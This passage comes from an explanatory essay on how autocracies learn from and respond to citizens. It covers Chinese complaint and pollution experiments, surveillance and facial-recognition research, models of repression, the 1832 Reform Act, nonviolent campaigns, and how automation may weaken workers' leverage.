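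On an average day, about 0.9 percent of the control plants broke a limit. Buntaine and colleagues estimate that public complaints lowered this rate by about 0.6 percentage points (roughly 60 percent) and private ones by about 0.2 points (roughly 25 percent). Public complaints also reduced the average concentration of sulfur dioxide in the plants' emissions by 12 percent and of organic pollution in their wastewater by about 4 percent, though the second estimate is less certain. Most of the large plants already had the equipment they needed to comply, and sometimes switched it off to save energy. Regulators were therefore asking them to pay to run it, rather than to close.

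Regulators might have moved inspectors from plants without complaints to plants with them. To check, the researchers had volunteers complain about 95 percent of the plants in some cities and 70 percent in others, whenever those plants broke a pollution limit. The plants that nobody complained about did not pollute detectably more in the cities with more complaints.

To isolate the effect of visibility, the researchers also paid a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to a randomly chosen half of the Weibo posts. The boosted posts averaged 10.6 likes and shares, and the others 0.7. This small difference raised the chance of a reply by 6 percentage points, from a base of 16 percent, and the chance that the bureau would send proof of an on-site inspection by 4 to 5 points, from a base of 7 percent. Both groups of posts came through the same channel and complained about the same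 kind of violation, so the regulators must have been reacting to the attention, or to what they thought it might lead to.

Reply rates were a poor guide to results. The bureaus answered 59 percent of ordinary private complaints and sent proof of an inspection for 21 percent, far more than for public posts without a boost. Yet the public complaints reduced violations more. Reply rates in the letter experiments could likewise overstate or understate how much officials improved conditions.

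Automated monitors had already recorded the violations, but that had not been enough to make regulators enforce the law. The complaints therefore gave regulators no new information about the pollution, but they showed that someone was angry about it, and the Weibo posts showed this to other people too.

### Pressure from below and from above

Together, these experiments suggest that officials might respond because of pressure from below, the fear that citizens will protest or otherwise cause trouble, or pressure from above, the fear of what superiors will do. Party leaders can't watch thousands of local offices themselves, so they use citizens' complaints to find out which officials are performing badly. Chen and colleagues tested each kind of pressure with a separate threat, and both threats made officials more likely to respond.

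The two kinds of pressure often reinforce each other. Environmental regulators told Buntaine and colleagues that a protest could end a regulator's career. A protest might also take up an official's time, scare off investors or make it harder to collect bribes. Chen and colleagues couldn't tell which of these the county officials feared.

Officials close to promotion may tolerate pollution until people complain about it publicly. Heads of environmental bureaus serve five-year terms and usually move up after completing one. Before the pollution experiment began, plants were more likely to break the limits where the bureau chief was in the last three years of a term. This fits with chiefs enforcing the limits less strictly on local industry to help the growth figures. Once the experiment started, public complaints reduced violations by about 1 percentage point in those places, compared with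 0.3 points where the chief was earlier in the term. This evidence is weaker than the main results because chiefs were not randomly assigned to stages of their terms.

One finding seems to contradict the county experiment. In some of the private complaints, Buntaine and colleagues threatened to tell higher-level officials, and it made almost no difference. The estimated effect on replies was 1 or 2 points, with a margin of error of about 6 points either way. The threat probably had little effect because all levels of government could already see complaints made through the official environmental platform, whereas a welfare request on a county website might never reach anyone higher up.

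Pressure from above helps citizens only when superiors want the same thing they do. The central government had set the pollution limits and created the welfare program, so citizens who complained were helping it enforce its own rules. It also benefited if people blamed the local bureau rather than the national leadership for the dirty air. Someone who objects to the central government's policy can't expect the same help. In this arrangement, local officials are accountable to the party, and citizens can trigger an inquiry but have no right to decide its outcome.

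Superiors need these complaints partly because human subordinates neglect their work and hide their mistakes. If AI systems did the work of a county office, obeyed orders and reported honestly, that reason for listening to the public would weaken, though the fear of protest might remain.

### Temples and lineages in Chinese villages

Some officials care what the public thinks because they live among the people they govern. Lily Tsai's *Accountability without Democracy* (2007) combines a survey of 316 villages in rural China with detailed case studies. She found that villages tended to have better roads, schools and water supplies if they had a certain kind of community group, such as a temple association or a lineage to which the whole village belonged. Village elections did not explain the difference.

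Tsai argues that a community group can hold village officials accountable only if it is open to everyone in the village and includes the officials. At a temple festival, for example, officials can gain respect among villagers for paying for a road or lose that respect for wasting public money. A lineage that covers only half the village gives its members a reason to favor their relatives. A church may bring villagers together, but the party discourages officials from joining, so the church has less influence over them.

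Tsai's study was observational, so it may be that villagers who cooperate well are better at both maintaining a temple and getting a road built. Even if she is right about the cause, the penalty is a loss of standing, which matters only to someone who wants the neighbors' respect. A minister in a distant capital might not care, and an AI system that did the village official's job would have no standing to lose.

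### Criticism, protest and censorship

Social media posts can alert officials to a problem, but they can also help people organize against the government. To study how Chinese censors deal with this, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts (2013) collected posts from nearly 1,400 social media sites soon after they appeared and later checked which ones had vanished. Chen and colleagues summarize the finding as censors targeting discussion of real-world collective action and leaving criticism of the government alone, since criticism contains information useful for governing. A post about a crowd gathering outside a local official's office was thus much more likely to disappear than one calling the official corrupt.

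This helps explain why the Weibo complaints about factories worked. Their writers asked a government bureau to enforce a government rule and didn't call on anyone to assemble. But the distinction has never been absolute. Many posts about strikes and protests spread on Weibo in its early years. In 2015, censors took down *Under the Dome*, a documentary about air pollution that did not call for protests but had attracted a huge audience within days.

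Officials in all these experiments could safely agree to the requests, because the letters asked only for information about an existing benefit or for enforcement of an existing law. None asked for an independent trade union, the release of a political prisoner or a limit on the party's powers. Chen and colleagues also did not measure whether counties went on to help real welfare applicants. They cite a 2013 survey of 29 provincial capitals in which 55 percent of people who had made complaints or suggestions to their local government said it had helped resolve their problem. This suggests that some replies lead to action, but the survey relies on people's own accounts.

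The experiments also can't show whether officials have become less responsive under Xi Jinping, who became party leader in November 2012. Officials gave useful replies to 43 percent of letters in 2012 and 2013, and any reply to 36 percent in 2017 and 2018, but these rates aren't comparable because the researchers wrote to different levels of government, asked for different things and counted replies differently. Measuring a trend would require sending the same letters to the same offices again. The pollution experiment does show that public complaints could still get results in 2020. The Japan Times (2022) described its findings as evidence that people still had considerable freedom to criticize polluters online, even as the government cracked down harder on political dissent.

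### The end of zero-COVID

Pressure from above can't explain a change in national policy, because national leaders have no superiors. Pressure from below may have helped end China's zero-COVID policy in late 2022. For almost three years the government had tried to stamp out every outbreak with mass testing, lockdowns and compulsory quarantine. On November 24 a fire in an apartment building in Urumqi, the capital of the Xinjiang region, killed ten people. Many Chinese people believed that lockdown barriers had hindered escape and rescue, which officials denied. Over the next few days people protested in Shanghai, Beijing and other cities, and some in Shanghai called on Xi to step down. On December 7 the government dropped most testing requirements and allowed people with mild infections to stay at home.

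The government had other reasons besides the protests to change course. The omicron variant spread so easily that lockdowns were failing to contain it, and officially reported infections had reached a record of about 40,000 a day in late November. The economy grew by only 3 percent that year, against a target of about 5.5 percent. The government had already begun to shorten quarantines on November 11, almost two weeks before the fire.

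These explanations involve different parts of the decision rule. The protests raised *p*, the added risk of unrest if the government refused to give way. The infections and the weak economy lowered *C*, what the government would lose by conceding, because the policy was already failing. Suppose the leadership would lose 100 units from serious unrest, and the protests raised *p* from 5 to 15 percent. The expected loss from refusing would rise from 5 to 15. The government would then concede if *C* were 10, but not if it were 40, as it might have been a year earlier. The protests and the failing policy could both have been necessary, in which case it makes little sense to ask which was the real cause.

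The timing suggests that the government was already moving toward looser rules and that the protests made it move faster. It reopened at the start of winter, when many elderly people had not had a booster shot, which suggests haste rather than a long-planned exit. But a government that had lost control of the virus might have hurried even without protests, and it's hard to tell from a single case how much the protests mattered. The police tracked down and detained some of the protesters, and no national leader lost office over the policy.

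## Surveillance as a substitute for listening to citizens

Rulers who punish criticism have trouble finding out what people think, because frightened citizens keep their views to themselves and subordinates hide their failures. Chinese leaders, for example, can use economic statistics as an easy way to monitor local officials, but *Juking the Stats*, a study of information problems in China, notes that dynamics inside a regime can also produce manipulated data. In CCP Watch's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective*, the political scientist Martin Dimitrov outlines the standard theory that dictators who can't gauge discontent repress too much and share too little, so their regimes should collapse often. He objects that single-party communist regimes outlast every other type of dictatorship, which suggests that they have found ways to learn what the public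 thinks.

Speaking to NCUSCR, a nonprofit focused on US-China relations, Dimitrov distinguished information that citizens volunteer, mainly through complaints, from information that the state extracts through surveillance. Communist Bulgaria relied heavily on extraction. Until the 1960s, according to the Wilson Center's *Ensuring Compliance*, its secret police recruited informants with rewards and punishments and used their reports to decide whom to intimidate, imprison or torture.

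Rulers can also learn from small protests over narrow economic matters such as unpaid wages. Tolerating them makes most sense when discontent is moderate, because rulers learn little from a protest when hardly anyone is angry, and it could grow into a revolt when nearly everyone is.

Distelhorst and Hou suggested that people keep sending complaints only if the government answers, so it has to serve them better where they demand more. This gives citizens a little leverage, because the government would lose something if they stopped writing. Complaints are also fairly safe for the government, since people write them individually instead of gathering outside a government building.

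### How cheap surveillance changes the calculation

Suppose letters reveal 60 of every 100 local grievances that could lead to unrest. A ruler who has no other source and ignores the letters until people stop writing loses all 60 warnings. But if the police already learn about 50 of those 60 by monitoring phones and social media, the ruler loses only 10. The ruler may still have other reasons to answer letters, but the need for information is now a weak reason.

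Surveillance can also reduce *p* in the decision rule by letting the police stop organizers before they act. A ruler may then refuse a demand that would once have been worth granting.

Xu (2020), in *To Repress or to Co-opt?*, develops this into a theory of how dictators choose between welfare and arrests. Committed opponents are the most likely to start a protest, but they need more moderate people to join them. A dictator who can't tell the two groups apart can offer everyone better public services, which won't satisfy the committed opponents but may keep moderates from joining them. If the dictator can identify the committed opponents, arresting them instead is often cheaper.

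In a hypothetical example, a ruler faces a 30 percent chance of an uprising that would cost 100. Welfare spending costs 10 and lowers the chance to 5 percent, for a total expected loss of 15. Arrests cost 4 and prevent the uprising if the police find the right people. If the police succeed 20 percent of the time, the expected loss from relying on arrests is 28, so the ruler chooses welfare. If they succeed 80 percent of the time, the loss falls to 10, and the ruler chooses arrests. The ruler switches from welfare to arrests when the police success rate rises above about 63 percent. Better surveillance can therefore lead a ruler to cut welfare even when citizens are as angry as before.

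### Police databases and welfare spending in China

Xu tested the theory on the Golden Shield Project, a surveillance system that China's Ministry of Public Security launched in 1998. Its first phase connected population databases to ID scanners in places such as hotels, internet cafés and train stations. If a petitioner on a watch list booked a ticket to Beijing or the provincial capital, the system alerted the local police, who sent officers to stop the trip. Many complaints in China carry weight because they can reach higher levels of government, and local governments could use surveillance to block them.

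About 40 prefectures, the level of government above counties, had finished the first phase by 2005, while some 280 had not. Counties in the early prefectures then increased their spending on police, prosecutors and courts by 3.6 to 11.6 percent more than the others did, depending on the statistical model. Their welfare spending rose too, but by about 31 million yuan less per county than in the others. The shortfall in welfare, education and farm spending was about 60 percent larger than the extra security spending, so Xu doubts that it arose simply because the money went to security.

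The second phase added street cameras, which the ministry piloted in 660 counties. On average, these counties detained roughly 0.1 more political prisoners per county each year than other counties, a large increase given that the average for all counties was 0.13. The number of hospital beds also grew by 2.4 percent less in the pilot counties, though the numbers of welfare centers and school students didn't detectably change.

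The evidence on detentions is more convincing than the evidence on spending, because detentions had followed almost the same trend in both sets of counties before the cameras arrived. The ministry had honored the 40 early prefectures for their excellent work, so their police may already have been unusually zealous, and the spending data end only two years after 2005. By 2017 the difference in detentions had disappeared. Xu suggests that the police may have already arrested most dissidents, or that citizens may have learned to hide, but couldn't test either explanation.

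### Facial recognition and local unrest

In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues studied facial recognition, which lets police identify people in camera footage. They combined 9,267 reports of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with almost three million government purchasing contracts and the records of 7,837 facial-recognition firms.

Local police bought more of this technology after unrest. A one-standard-deviation increase in a prefecture's unrest raised purchases by about 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. The police also bought more high-resolution cameras. A year after buying AI, police departments hired fewer officers, and a larger share of those they hired worked at desks.

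The police bought the technology where they expected trouble, so simply comparing places that had more of it with places that had less wouldn't show whether it reduced unrest. Beraja and colleagues used the weather instead. When there is unrest somewhere in China, conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a particular prefecture. They estimated how strongly such weather predicted unrest in each place and whether the link was weaker where the police already owned more AI.

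The link was weaker by about a quarter for each additional standard deviation of police AI. When the researchers considered AI and cameras together, the link weakened by more than half, while cameras alone made no detectable difference. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies didn't detectably weaken the link either, which counts against the idea that well-run or modern local governments explain the result. However, the main estimate for AI alone is significant only at the 10 percent level in the simplest version of the analysis, and the police did not acquire the technology at random.

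Only about a quarter of the recorded events were protests. The rest were demands, such as calls for aid or a new policy, and threats, such as a threat to boycott. The results were similar for all three. Facial recognition may therefore have discouraged some public demands that could have helped a government learn what was wrong.

The purchases also helped the industry. Two years after winning its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a firm had released about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of 48.6 percent. Many were for commercial customers, and firms with such contracts became about three times as likely to start exporting. Unrest thus led to better technology, which the police could use against later unrest. But Beraja and colleagues don't claim that AI is the main reason for China's political stability. In November 2022, two years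 after their data end, people protested against zero-COVID in Beijing and Shanghai despite the many cameras there.

### Cheaper organizing and cheaper repression

The technology that helps the police watch people also helps people organize. *Digital Authoritarianism and the Future of Human Rights* (2021) contains a model in which better technology lowers the cost of both. Let *S* be the chance that the government stops an opposition group before it can organize, and *G* the chance that a group that does organize brings the government down. The government falls with probability

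(1 − *S*) × *G*

If opponents work harder, *G* rises, and the government gains more from additional repression. If the government represses more, 1 − *S* shrinks, and opponents gain less from additional effort. So the government represses more when organizing becomes easier, and opponents organize less when repression becomes easier. Either change increases repression, so in this model better technology always increases the chance that the government stops its opponents early.

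That doesn't necessarily make the government safer. If *S* is 50 percent and *G* is 20 percent, the chance that it falls is 10 percent. If technology raises *S* to 80 percent and *G* to 30 percent, the chance drops to 6 percent. But if technology instead raises *G* to 60 percent, the chance is 12 percent, even though the government now stops far more groups. In this model, fewer mass arrests and shootings of protesters also wouldn't necessarily show that human rights had improved, because they might mean only that nobody had managed to organize a protest.

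### Dependence on the security agency

Rulers rely on security agencies for surveillance and arrests, and these agencies have interests of their own. Dragu and Przeworski (2018) modeled this relationship in *Preventive Repression*. In their model, the agency can enrich itself through "politics," using its influence to take a share of what the ruler gains from holding power, or through "corruption," such as extorting businesses, which takes nothing from the ruler.

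In the model, the ruler and the agency both do better, and the ruler is more likely to stay in power, when the agency can take money only from the ruler and not from other people. This is because corruption weakens the agency's incentive to look for threats. Suppose an agency takes 30 of the ruler's 100 units of income. It loses all 30 if the ruler falls, so it has good reason to look for threats. An agency that collects 30 in bribes, and expects to go on collecting them under the next ruler, has much less reason to look.

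The ruler therefore gains protection against the public by giving the agency a stake in power. If better surveillance makes the agency more useful, it might also demand a larger share. The agency may also know what the ruler's rivals are saying, and it can choose what to report. Xu expects the opposite effect, because digital surveillance needs fewer human agents and probably makes dictators less reliant on the military, which would lower the risk of a coup. Both effects could occur together, since a ruler might need far fewer informants and soldiers but depend more heavily on the few people who run the monitoring system.

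### What surveillance misses

Surveillance may also give the ruler a false picture of public opinion, because people behave differently when they expect to be watched. CNAS (2020), an American think tank, treats this as an advantage for despots, since citizens restrain themselves without physical repression. But those citizens also stop revealing what they think. Surveys already show signs of this in China, where unusually many people decline to answer questions about the regime, although most other autocracies don't have this pattern.

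*The Authoritarian Data Problem* (Yang and Roberts, 2023) argues that censorship and propaganda make a country's data more uniform, which influences AI trained on it, including AI that developers in democracies build. This could also affect a ruler's own monitoring system. If censors have deleted most complaints about a policy, a model trained on the remaining posts has few examples of such complaints. If the police label people as dangerous because officers arrested similar people before, a model trained on those labels may learn whom the police usually suspect and miss everyone else.

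But this weakness may not last. Yang and Roberts also point out that data from democracies, where people speak more freely, is valuable for repressive AI in autocracies. A government could train a model on foreign posts to recognize how people express anger, then use it to detect milder signs of anger at home.

Even an accurate surveillance system can flag mostly harmless people when its targets are rare. In a city of one million with 100 potential organizers, a system that correctly flags 90 percent of them and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else would flag 90 organizers and about 10,000 harmless people. Arresting everyone on the list would be close to indiscriminate repression, which, as Xu notes, can damage the economy and provoke a backlash. The police would need other information to narrow the list.

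Preventive repression also makes protest less predictable, according to a model in *Surveillance of Repression* (Andirin, Neggers and colleagues, 2025). One possible reason is that the police close a square whenever they expect a crowd, so the protests that still take place are mostly ones they didn't expect. The police also can't easily learn from their successes. If nobody comes to a square they blocked because a system predicted a protest, they don't know whether they prevented a protest or reacted to a false alarm.

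These errors don't necessarily help citizens. The opposition also finds a frightened public hard to read, so it may miss its best chance to act. And a ruler who wrongly believes that people are content will see no need to make concessions.

### Better services without accountability

A government could instead use surveillance to serve people better, for example by noticing from online posts that a clinic had run out of medicine and restocking it before anyone complained. This has precedents without AI. Dimitrov argues that communist regimes in Bulgaria and China did best when they relied less on mass repression and more on a welfare state that anticipated what citizens would ask for.

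A government that used surveillance to find and fix problems would be responsive, but citizens would have no way to make it keep responding. It would also decide which problems counted. It might restock a clinic after reading posts about shortages, then use the same posts to identify a nurse who wanted an independent union.

Information alone may not improve services. In the Chinese pollution experiment, regulators already had the readings but did much more once people complained. If the government discovers a problem by reading private messages, citizens don't learn that others share it, so they are no better able to act together.

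### Language models in state monitoring

A language model can sort what people write by topic and summarize it. This is closer to the work of clerks who open letters to the mayor than to the use of facial recognition to show police who was in a square. A government could use a language model to process far more complaints, or to collect grievances from people who never meant to address the government.

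The evidence from 2025 shows that some governments and contractors wanted such tools, but not how well they worked. In February OpenAI reported that it had banned ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, whose users had written sales pitches and corrected code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the pitches, the tool sent Chinese security services live reports about protests in Western countries, though a seller has reason to exaggerate. The tool appeared to rely partly on a version of Llama, a model whose weights Meta had published, so OpenAI couldn't disable it by closing the accounts. In October OpenAI described another banned user, apparently linked to a Chinese government body, who had asked for help planning a system to track Uyghurs and other people by comparing their travel bookings with police records.

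Democracies also monitor people, but legislatures and courts can sometimes intervene. Edward Snowden exposed the US government's mass collection of phone records in 2013, and Congress restricted it two years later. In March 2025, Axios reported that the State Department was using AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of foreign students and to cancel the visas of those who appeared to support Hamas. That September, in a case brought by associations of academics, a federal judge in Boston ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for deportation over pro-Palestinian speech. Noncitizen professors had testified that they were keeping quiet about politics for fear of losing the right to stay.

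## Strikes and mass protest when human labor is needed less

Even under heavy surveillance, people sometimes act together, and they can then hurt a government. Strikers can stop production, and crowds can block roads, airports and ministries. A large turnout also shows the ruler and the public how many people object, and it may be a sign of a coming revolt. Only stopping production depends directly on people having jobs, so automation would weaken that threat first.

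### Why a promise may not prevent a revolt

In the nineteenth century, many Western elites gave the vote to poorer people who were likely to tax them. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and its taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to 19 percent in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* that elites gave up this power because they feared revolution and could not prevent it at a smaller loss to themselves.

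Keeping power and paying the poor to stay calm would have cost the elite less, but the poor would not have trusted the payments to last. Poor people can organize a revolt only at certain moments, and once the moment passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying. The vote solves this commitment problem because it lets the poor majority set taxes itself, even after the threat of revolt has passed. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024), in its background paper for the economics prize that Acemoglu and Robinson shared, uses the same problem to explain why harmful institutions persist.

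Suppose a poor household earns 10 a year, and the highest workable tax on the rich would add 6. Democracy would therefore give the household 16 every year. A revolution would destroy much of the economy but leave the household with 14 a year for good. If the elite keeps power, it pays the extra 6 only in years when a revolt is possible. Let *q* be the chance that any given year is one of these, and suppose the household values each year's income at 90 percent of the previous year's. When a revolt is possible, the elite's offer is worth as much to the household as a steady income of

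16 − 5.4 × (1 − *q*)

If *q* is 20 percent, the offer is worth 11.7, which is less than 14, so the household revolts unless it gets the vote. If *q* is 80 percent, the offer is worth 14.9, so payments alone are enough to prevent a revolt.

A more frequent threat of revolution can make elites less likely to share power, because the poor can count on the payments continuing. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which then had the most developed socialist party, introduced a welfare state. *Democratization as a Continuous Choice* (2020) notes that they later corrected the formal proposition behind this result, so the example illustrates their reasoning rather than an exact threshold. They also accept that changing values, rivalry within the elite and pressure from the middle class contributed to democratization, and that the threat of revolution mattered less for women's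 suffrage.

### The Swing riots and the 1832 Reform Act

Fear of revolt is hard to measure, but the timing of the Swing riots in England helps researchers study it. Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, farm laborers burned haystacks, extorted money and food, and smashed the threshing machines that had made their poverty worse. The riots were named after the mythical "Captain Swing," whose signature appeared on many of the threatening letters. Most of the riots fell between two general elections. The second, in 1831, was in effect a referendum on parliamentary reform, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed.

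Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization Under the Threat of Revolution*, mapped 2,818 riots and counted how many took place within 10 kilometers of each of England's 244 constituencies. Controlling for earlier Whig support and local conditions, they found that each additional riot was associated with a 0.47 percentage point increase in the share of seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies. That share rose from 42.9 percent in 1830 to 56.6 percent in 1831, and by their estimate the riots account for 5.2 points of the increase. Aidt and Franck describe this as about half, though it is closer to two-fifths.

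Two findings suggest that laborers did not riot mainly in places that were already turning toward reform. The number of local riots did not predict the result of the 1830 election, which took place before the riots peaked, and riots 50 to 75 kilometers away had no detectable effect in 1831. Because the riots spread along the roads from Sevenoaks, a village in Kent, Aidt and Franck also compared constituencies by their travel time from the village, which should affect the vote only through the number of riots. This method and another that matched similar constituencies gave estimates two to five times as large.

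In *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, Saiegh (2024) argues that the Sevenoaks method gives larger estimates because it doesn't allow the riots' effects to vary by place. Saiegh concludes that the evidence supports neither the claim that the riots were instrumental in passing the bill nor the claim that fear of revolution drove voters to the Whigs. The smaller estimate still shows that voters near the riots moved further toward reform, but it can't show why. Voters who saw haystacks burning might have feared a revolution or decided that the existing Parliament governed badly.

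Members of Parliament seem to have had other motives too. Aidt and Franck's *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?* examines the vote of March 1831, which the reform bill survived by 302 to 301. Rural riots had no detectable influence on how members voted. Violence in towns had some, but petitions and peaceful agitation mattered more. Members from counties that stood to gain seats were also more likely to support the bill. Because the majority was a single vote, several of these influences could each have been decisive. The prime minister, Charles Grey, said he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution," but he and other leading Whigs had favored it long before the riots.

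The rioters did not get the vote. The government sent troops to suppress the riots, and the Reform Act increased the electorate only from 2–3 percent of the English population to 4–6 percent, mostly by adding people with property. This fits poorly with Acemoglu and Robinson's model, in which giving the vote to a minority does nothing to assure the poor of future payments. The elite may instead have wanted to separate the middle class from the poor, so that a revolt would have fewer leaders. The riots are therefore better evidence that disorder can influence people in power than that it wins power for those who take part.

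Britain is also only one case. Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* quotes the objection that many large demonstrations brought no obvious reform. Von Knebel (2026), in *Tearing at the Seams?*, doubts that fear of overthrow was the main cause of modern democracy, partly because countries with heavily armed citizens are no more likely to be democratic. That is a weak test, since people can make a country hard to govern without guns. Von Knebel's alternative explanations also give people leverage, because rulers needed willing soldiers and, as industry developed, educated workers. Automation could reduce the need for both.

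### Nonviolent and violent campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, compares peaceful and armed uprisings around the world. According to Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025), they studied 323 campaigns from 1900 to 2006, all of which had at least 1,000 participants and aimed to overthrow a regime or end foreign rule. They generally counted a campaign as successful only if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak, so India's independence movement counted as only a partial success. More than half of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about a quarter of the violent ones.

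*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the data to 2019 and found nearly the same gap among the 565 campaigns that had ended.

| Outcome, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

Chenoweth attributes the greater success of unarmed campaigns mainly to their size. They attract more people from more parts of society, so they are more likely to win over business owners, officials and soldiers.

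But the success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell from 65 percent in the 1990s to less than 34 percent after 2010, and the rate for violent campaigns fell to 8 percent. Over the same period, the average share of the population taking part in a nonviolent campaign at its peak fell from 2.7 to 1.3 percent. In 2020, Chenoweth attributed most of the decline to changes in the movements. They had come to rely on marches, which people could organize quickly online, and neglected general strikes, which disrupt the economy more. More than half of the movements also had a violent fringe, up from about a third. By 2025, according to Harvard Magazine, Chenoweth was putting more emphasis on governments, which had learned to keep their security forces loyal and to help each other. These explanations overlap, because better repression would also make movements smaller.

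The most recent success rate in Harvard Magazine, from July 2025, was still below 34 percent. The *Nonviolent Action Lab* page of the Ash Center, the Harvard center where Chenoweth works, gives a failure rate of about 90 percent for mass movements demanding democracy since 2010, but doesn't include an explanation of how they were counted. That figure may be based on a stricter definition of success, since a movement can remove a ruler without getting democracy.

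One of the main objections to this research concerns its definition of success, which Chenoweth acknowledges is contested. A one-year limit excludes slow victories, and a ruler's fall can count as a success even if a general takes over. The labels are also rough, since about 40 percent of the "nonviolent" campaigns had a violent fringe.

Another objection is that the data omit any movement the police break up before it reaches 1,000 people. People may also choose peaceful protest where the government already looks weak, and take up arms where peaceful protest seems hopeless. Peaceful campaigns would then succeed more often even if the method made no difference. Chenoweth reports that the advantage remains after accounting for the type of regime, its military strength and its use of repression.

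Crabtree and Holbein (2026) reanalyzed the 2011 results in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?* and found that Chenoweth and Stephan had misreported some of them in their own favor. Modest changes to the statistical models also weakened the findings. Crabtree and Holbein conclude that the data give no clear basis for saying that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though they found no evidence that nonviolence backfires. The gap in success rates may therefore partly reflect where people chose to fight rather than their methods.

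### Whether industrial workers make a difference

*Who Revolts?* (Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig, 2019) examined who took part in opposition campaigns around the world since 1900. Democracy was more likely to follow campaigns dominated by industrial workers or the urban middle class than those dominated by other groups, such as peasants or soldiers. The evidence was most consistent for industrial workers. These workers had reasons to want political rights, and they had unions, lived close together in cities and could stop production.

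The comparison can't separate the effect of the power to stop production from the effects of the other advantages that come with it. Countries with many factory workers also tend to be richer and more urban. *Pillars of Protest*, a report from Norway's development agency, Norad, finds that mass movements succeed more often when they cross social divisions and build on existing organizations. If unions matter mainly because they connect people, automation could weaken protest by closing the workplaces where people meet, even before strikes lose their economic effect.

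Workers' influence has also varied widely between countries and periods. Boix (2021) argues in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy* that the first factories made full democracy harder to achieve, because low wages and high profits sharpened the conflict between workers and owners. Democracy became secure in advanced economies only after industry came to rely on better-trained workers and wages rose. In South Africa, many white business owners turned against apartheid after Black workers' strikes, but they were also under pressure from boycotts and international sanctions.

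### What a strike costs as labor's share falls

A rough estimate of the output lost in a strike is

share of output produced by labor × share of workers on strike

If labor produces 60 percent of output and a fifth of workers strike, the economy loses 12 percent of its output while the strike lasts. If labor produces 10 percent, the loss is 2 percent. Under the decision rule, workers would then have to be six times as likely to strike in order to win the same concession. This assumes that the strikers are typical workers, that wages reflect what people produce and that everything else keeps running.

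Automation could also make the economy much larger. If output grew sixfold, 2 percent of the new economy would equal 12 percent of the old one, so the strike would destroy as much as before. But the government would have far more left over, and could more easily wait for the strikers to run out of money. (It would also lose less tax revenue if wages made up a small part of the economy.)

Labor's share has so far changed much less than in this example. Boix reports that the American labor share was about 64 percent of national income for much of the postwar period and about 58 percent from the mid-1980s onward. By the same rough calculation, the loss from a strike by a fifth of workers would have fallen only from 12.8 to 11.6 percent of output.

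The calculation is least reliable when the strikers run something the rest of the economy depends on, such as a port, a power grid or a data center. If AI systems in data centers produced half of a country's output, and 0.5 percent of its workers kept the power on, those workers could halve output by shutting the data centers down, even though their wages were a tiny part of the economy. Automation could therefore concentrate workers' leverage in a few jobs before removing it altogether.

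The coronavirus pandemic provided some evidence of this kind of leverage. Chenoweth describes how nurses, grocery workers and warehouse staff often won masks, gloves and hazard pay by walking out, because the public couldn't do without them. In February 2020, hospital workers in Hong Kong struck to demand that the government close the border with mainland China, and the government closed all but three of the checkpoints. The Hong Kong strike is more relevant here because the strikers demanded a change in public policy rather than better pay or safety for themselves.

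A small group is also cheap to satisfy. If labor earns 10 percent of output and the power workers earn average wages, they receive 0.05 percent of output, so doubling their pay costs only another 0.05 percent. A government that would lose half the economy in a strike could afford this, and the power workers might then have no reason to strike on behalf of anyone else. The government could also ban strikes in these jobs, train replacements or automate the jobs first. In the full-automation scenario that Boix considers, the owners of capital receive all the income and no human works at any stage of production, so nobody could strike, even at a bottleneck.

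### How far automation had gone by December 2026

AI systems improved quickly at paid remote work in 2026. The Remote Labor Index measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects at least as well as a human professional. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of the projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

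The index covers only separate projects that a freelancer can do remotely, so 41 percent is not the share of all jobs that AI could do. It leaves out nurses, electricians and dockworkers, and the model still fell short of the professional on most of the projects. But a strike by freelance designers or programmers would already be less threatening than in 2025, because their clients could try an AI system instead.

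Businesses have adopted AI more slowly than its abilities have grown. According to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), about a quarter of American businesses use AI, including more than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms. These figures count a firm that uses AI for a few tasks the same as one that has replaced a whole department with it, so they don't measure how much labor AI has replaced. An economy in which human labor produces only 10 percent of output remains hypothetical, and a large strike would still be expensive almost everywhere.

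### Protest without leverage at work

People without jobs to strike from can still bring down a government by protesting. In *Why Gen-Z Is Rising* (2026), Chenoweth and Matthew Cebul describe a wave of protests led by people under about 30, with many of the protests in countries with high youth unemployment. In Bangladesh, the government killed hundreds of people in July 2024, but the killings made the public angrier, and Prime Minister Sheikh Hasina fled in August. Protests in 2025 also brought down the governments of Nepal, where about 20 percent of young people were unemployed, and Madagascar, where the military took power. In *The 2025 Surge in Global Protests Is Continuing in 2026* (2026), the European Democracy Hub expected the wave to continue.

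These movements have found it harder to get what they wanted afterward. Chenoweth and Cebul cite research on 209 nonviolent campaigns between 1990 and 2020, which were more than twice as likely to succeed if young people made up over half of the front line rather than under a tenth. But another study they cite found no link between youth participation and lower youth unemployment in the following years. *Does Nonviolent Action Still Work?*, a later article in the Journal of Democracy, likewise describes mass movements as able to topple dictators but struggling to secure democracy. Protesters who can keep withholding something, such as their labor, after the ruler falls may be better able to bargain with the next one.

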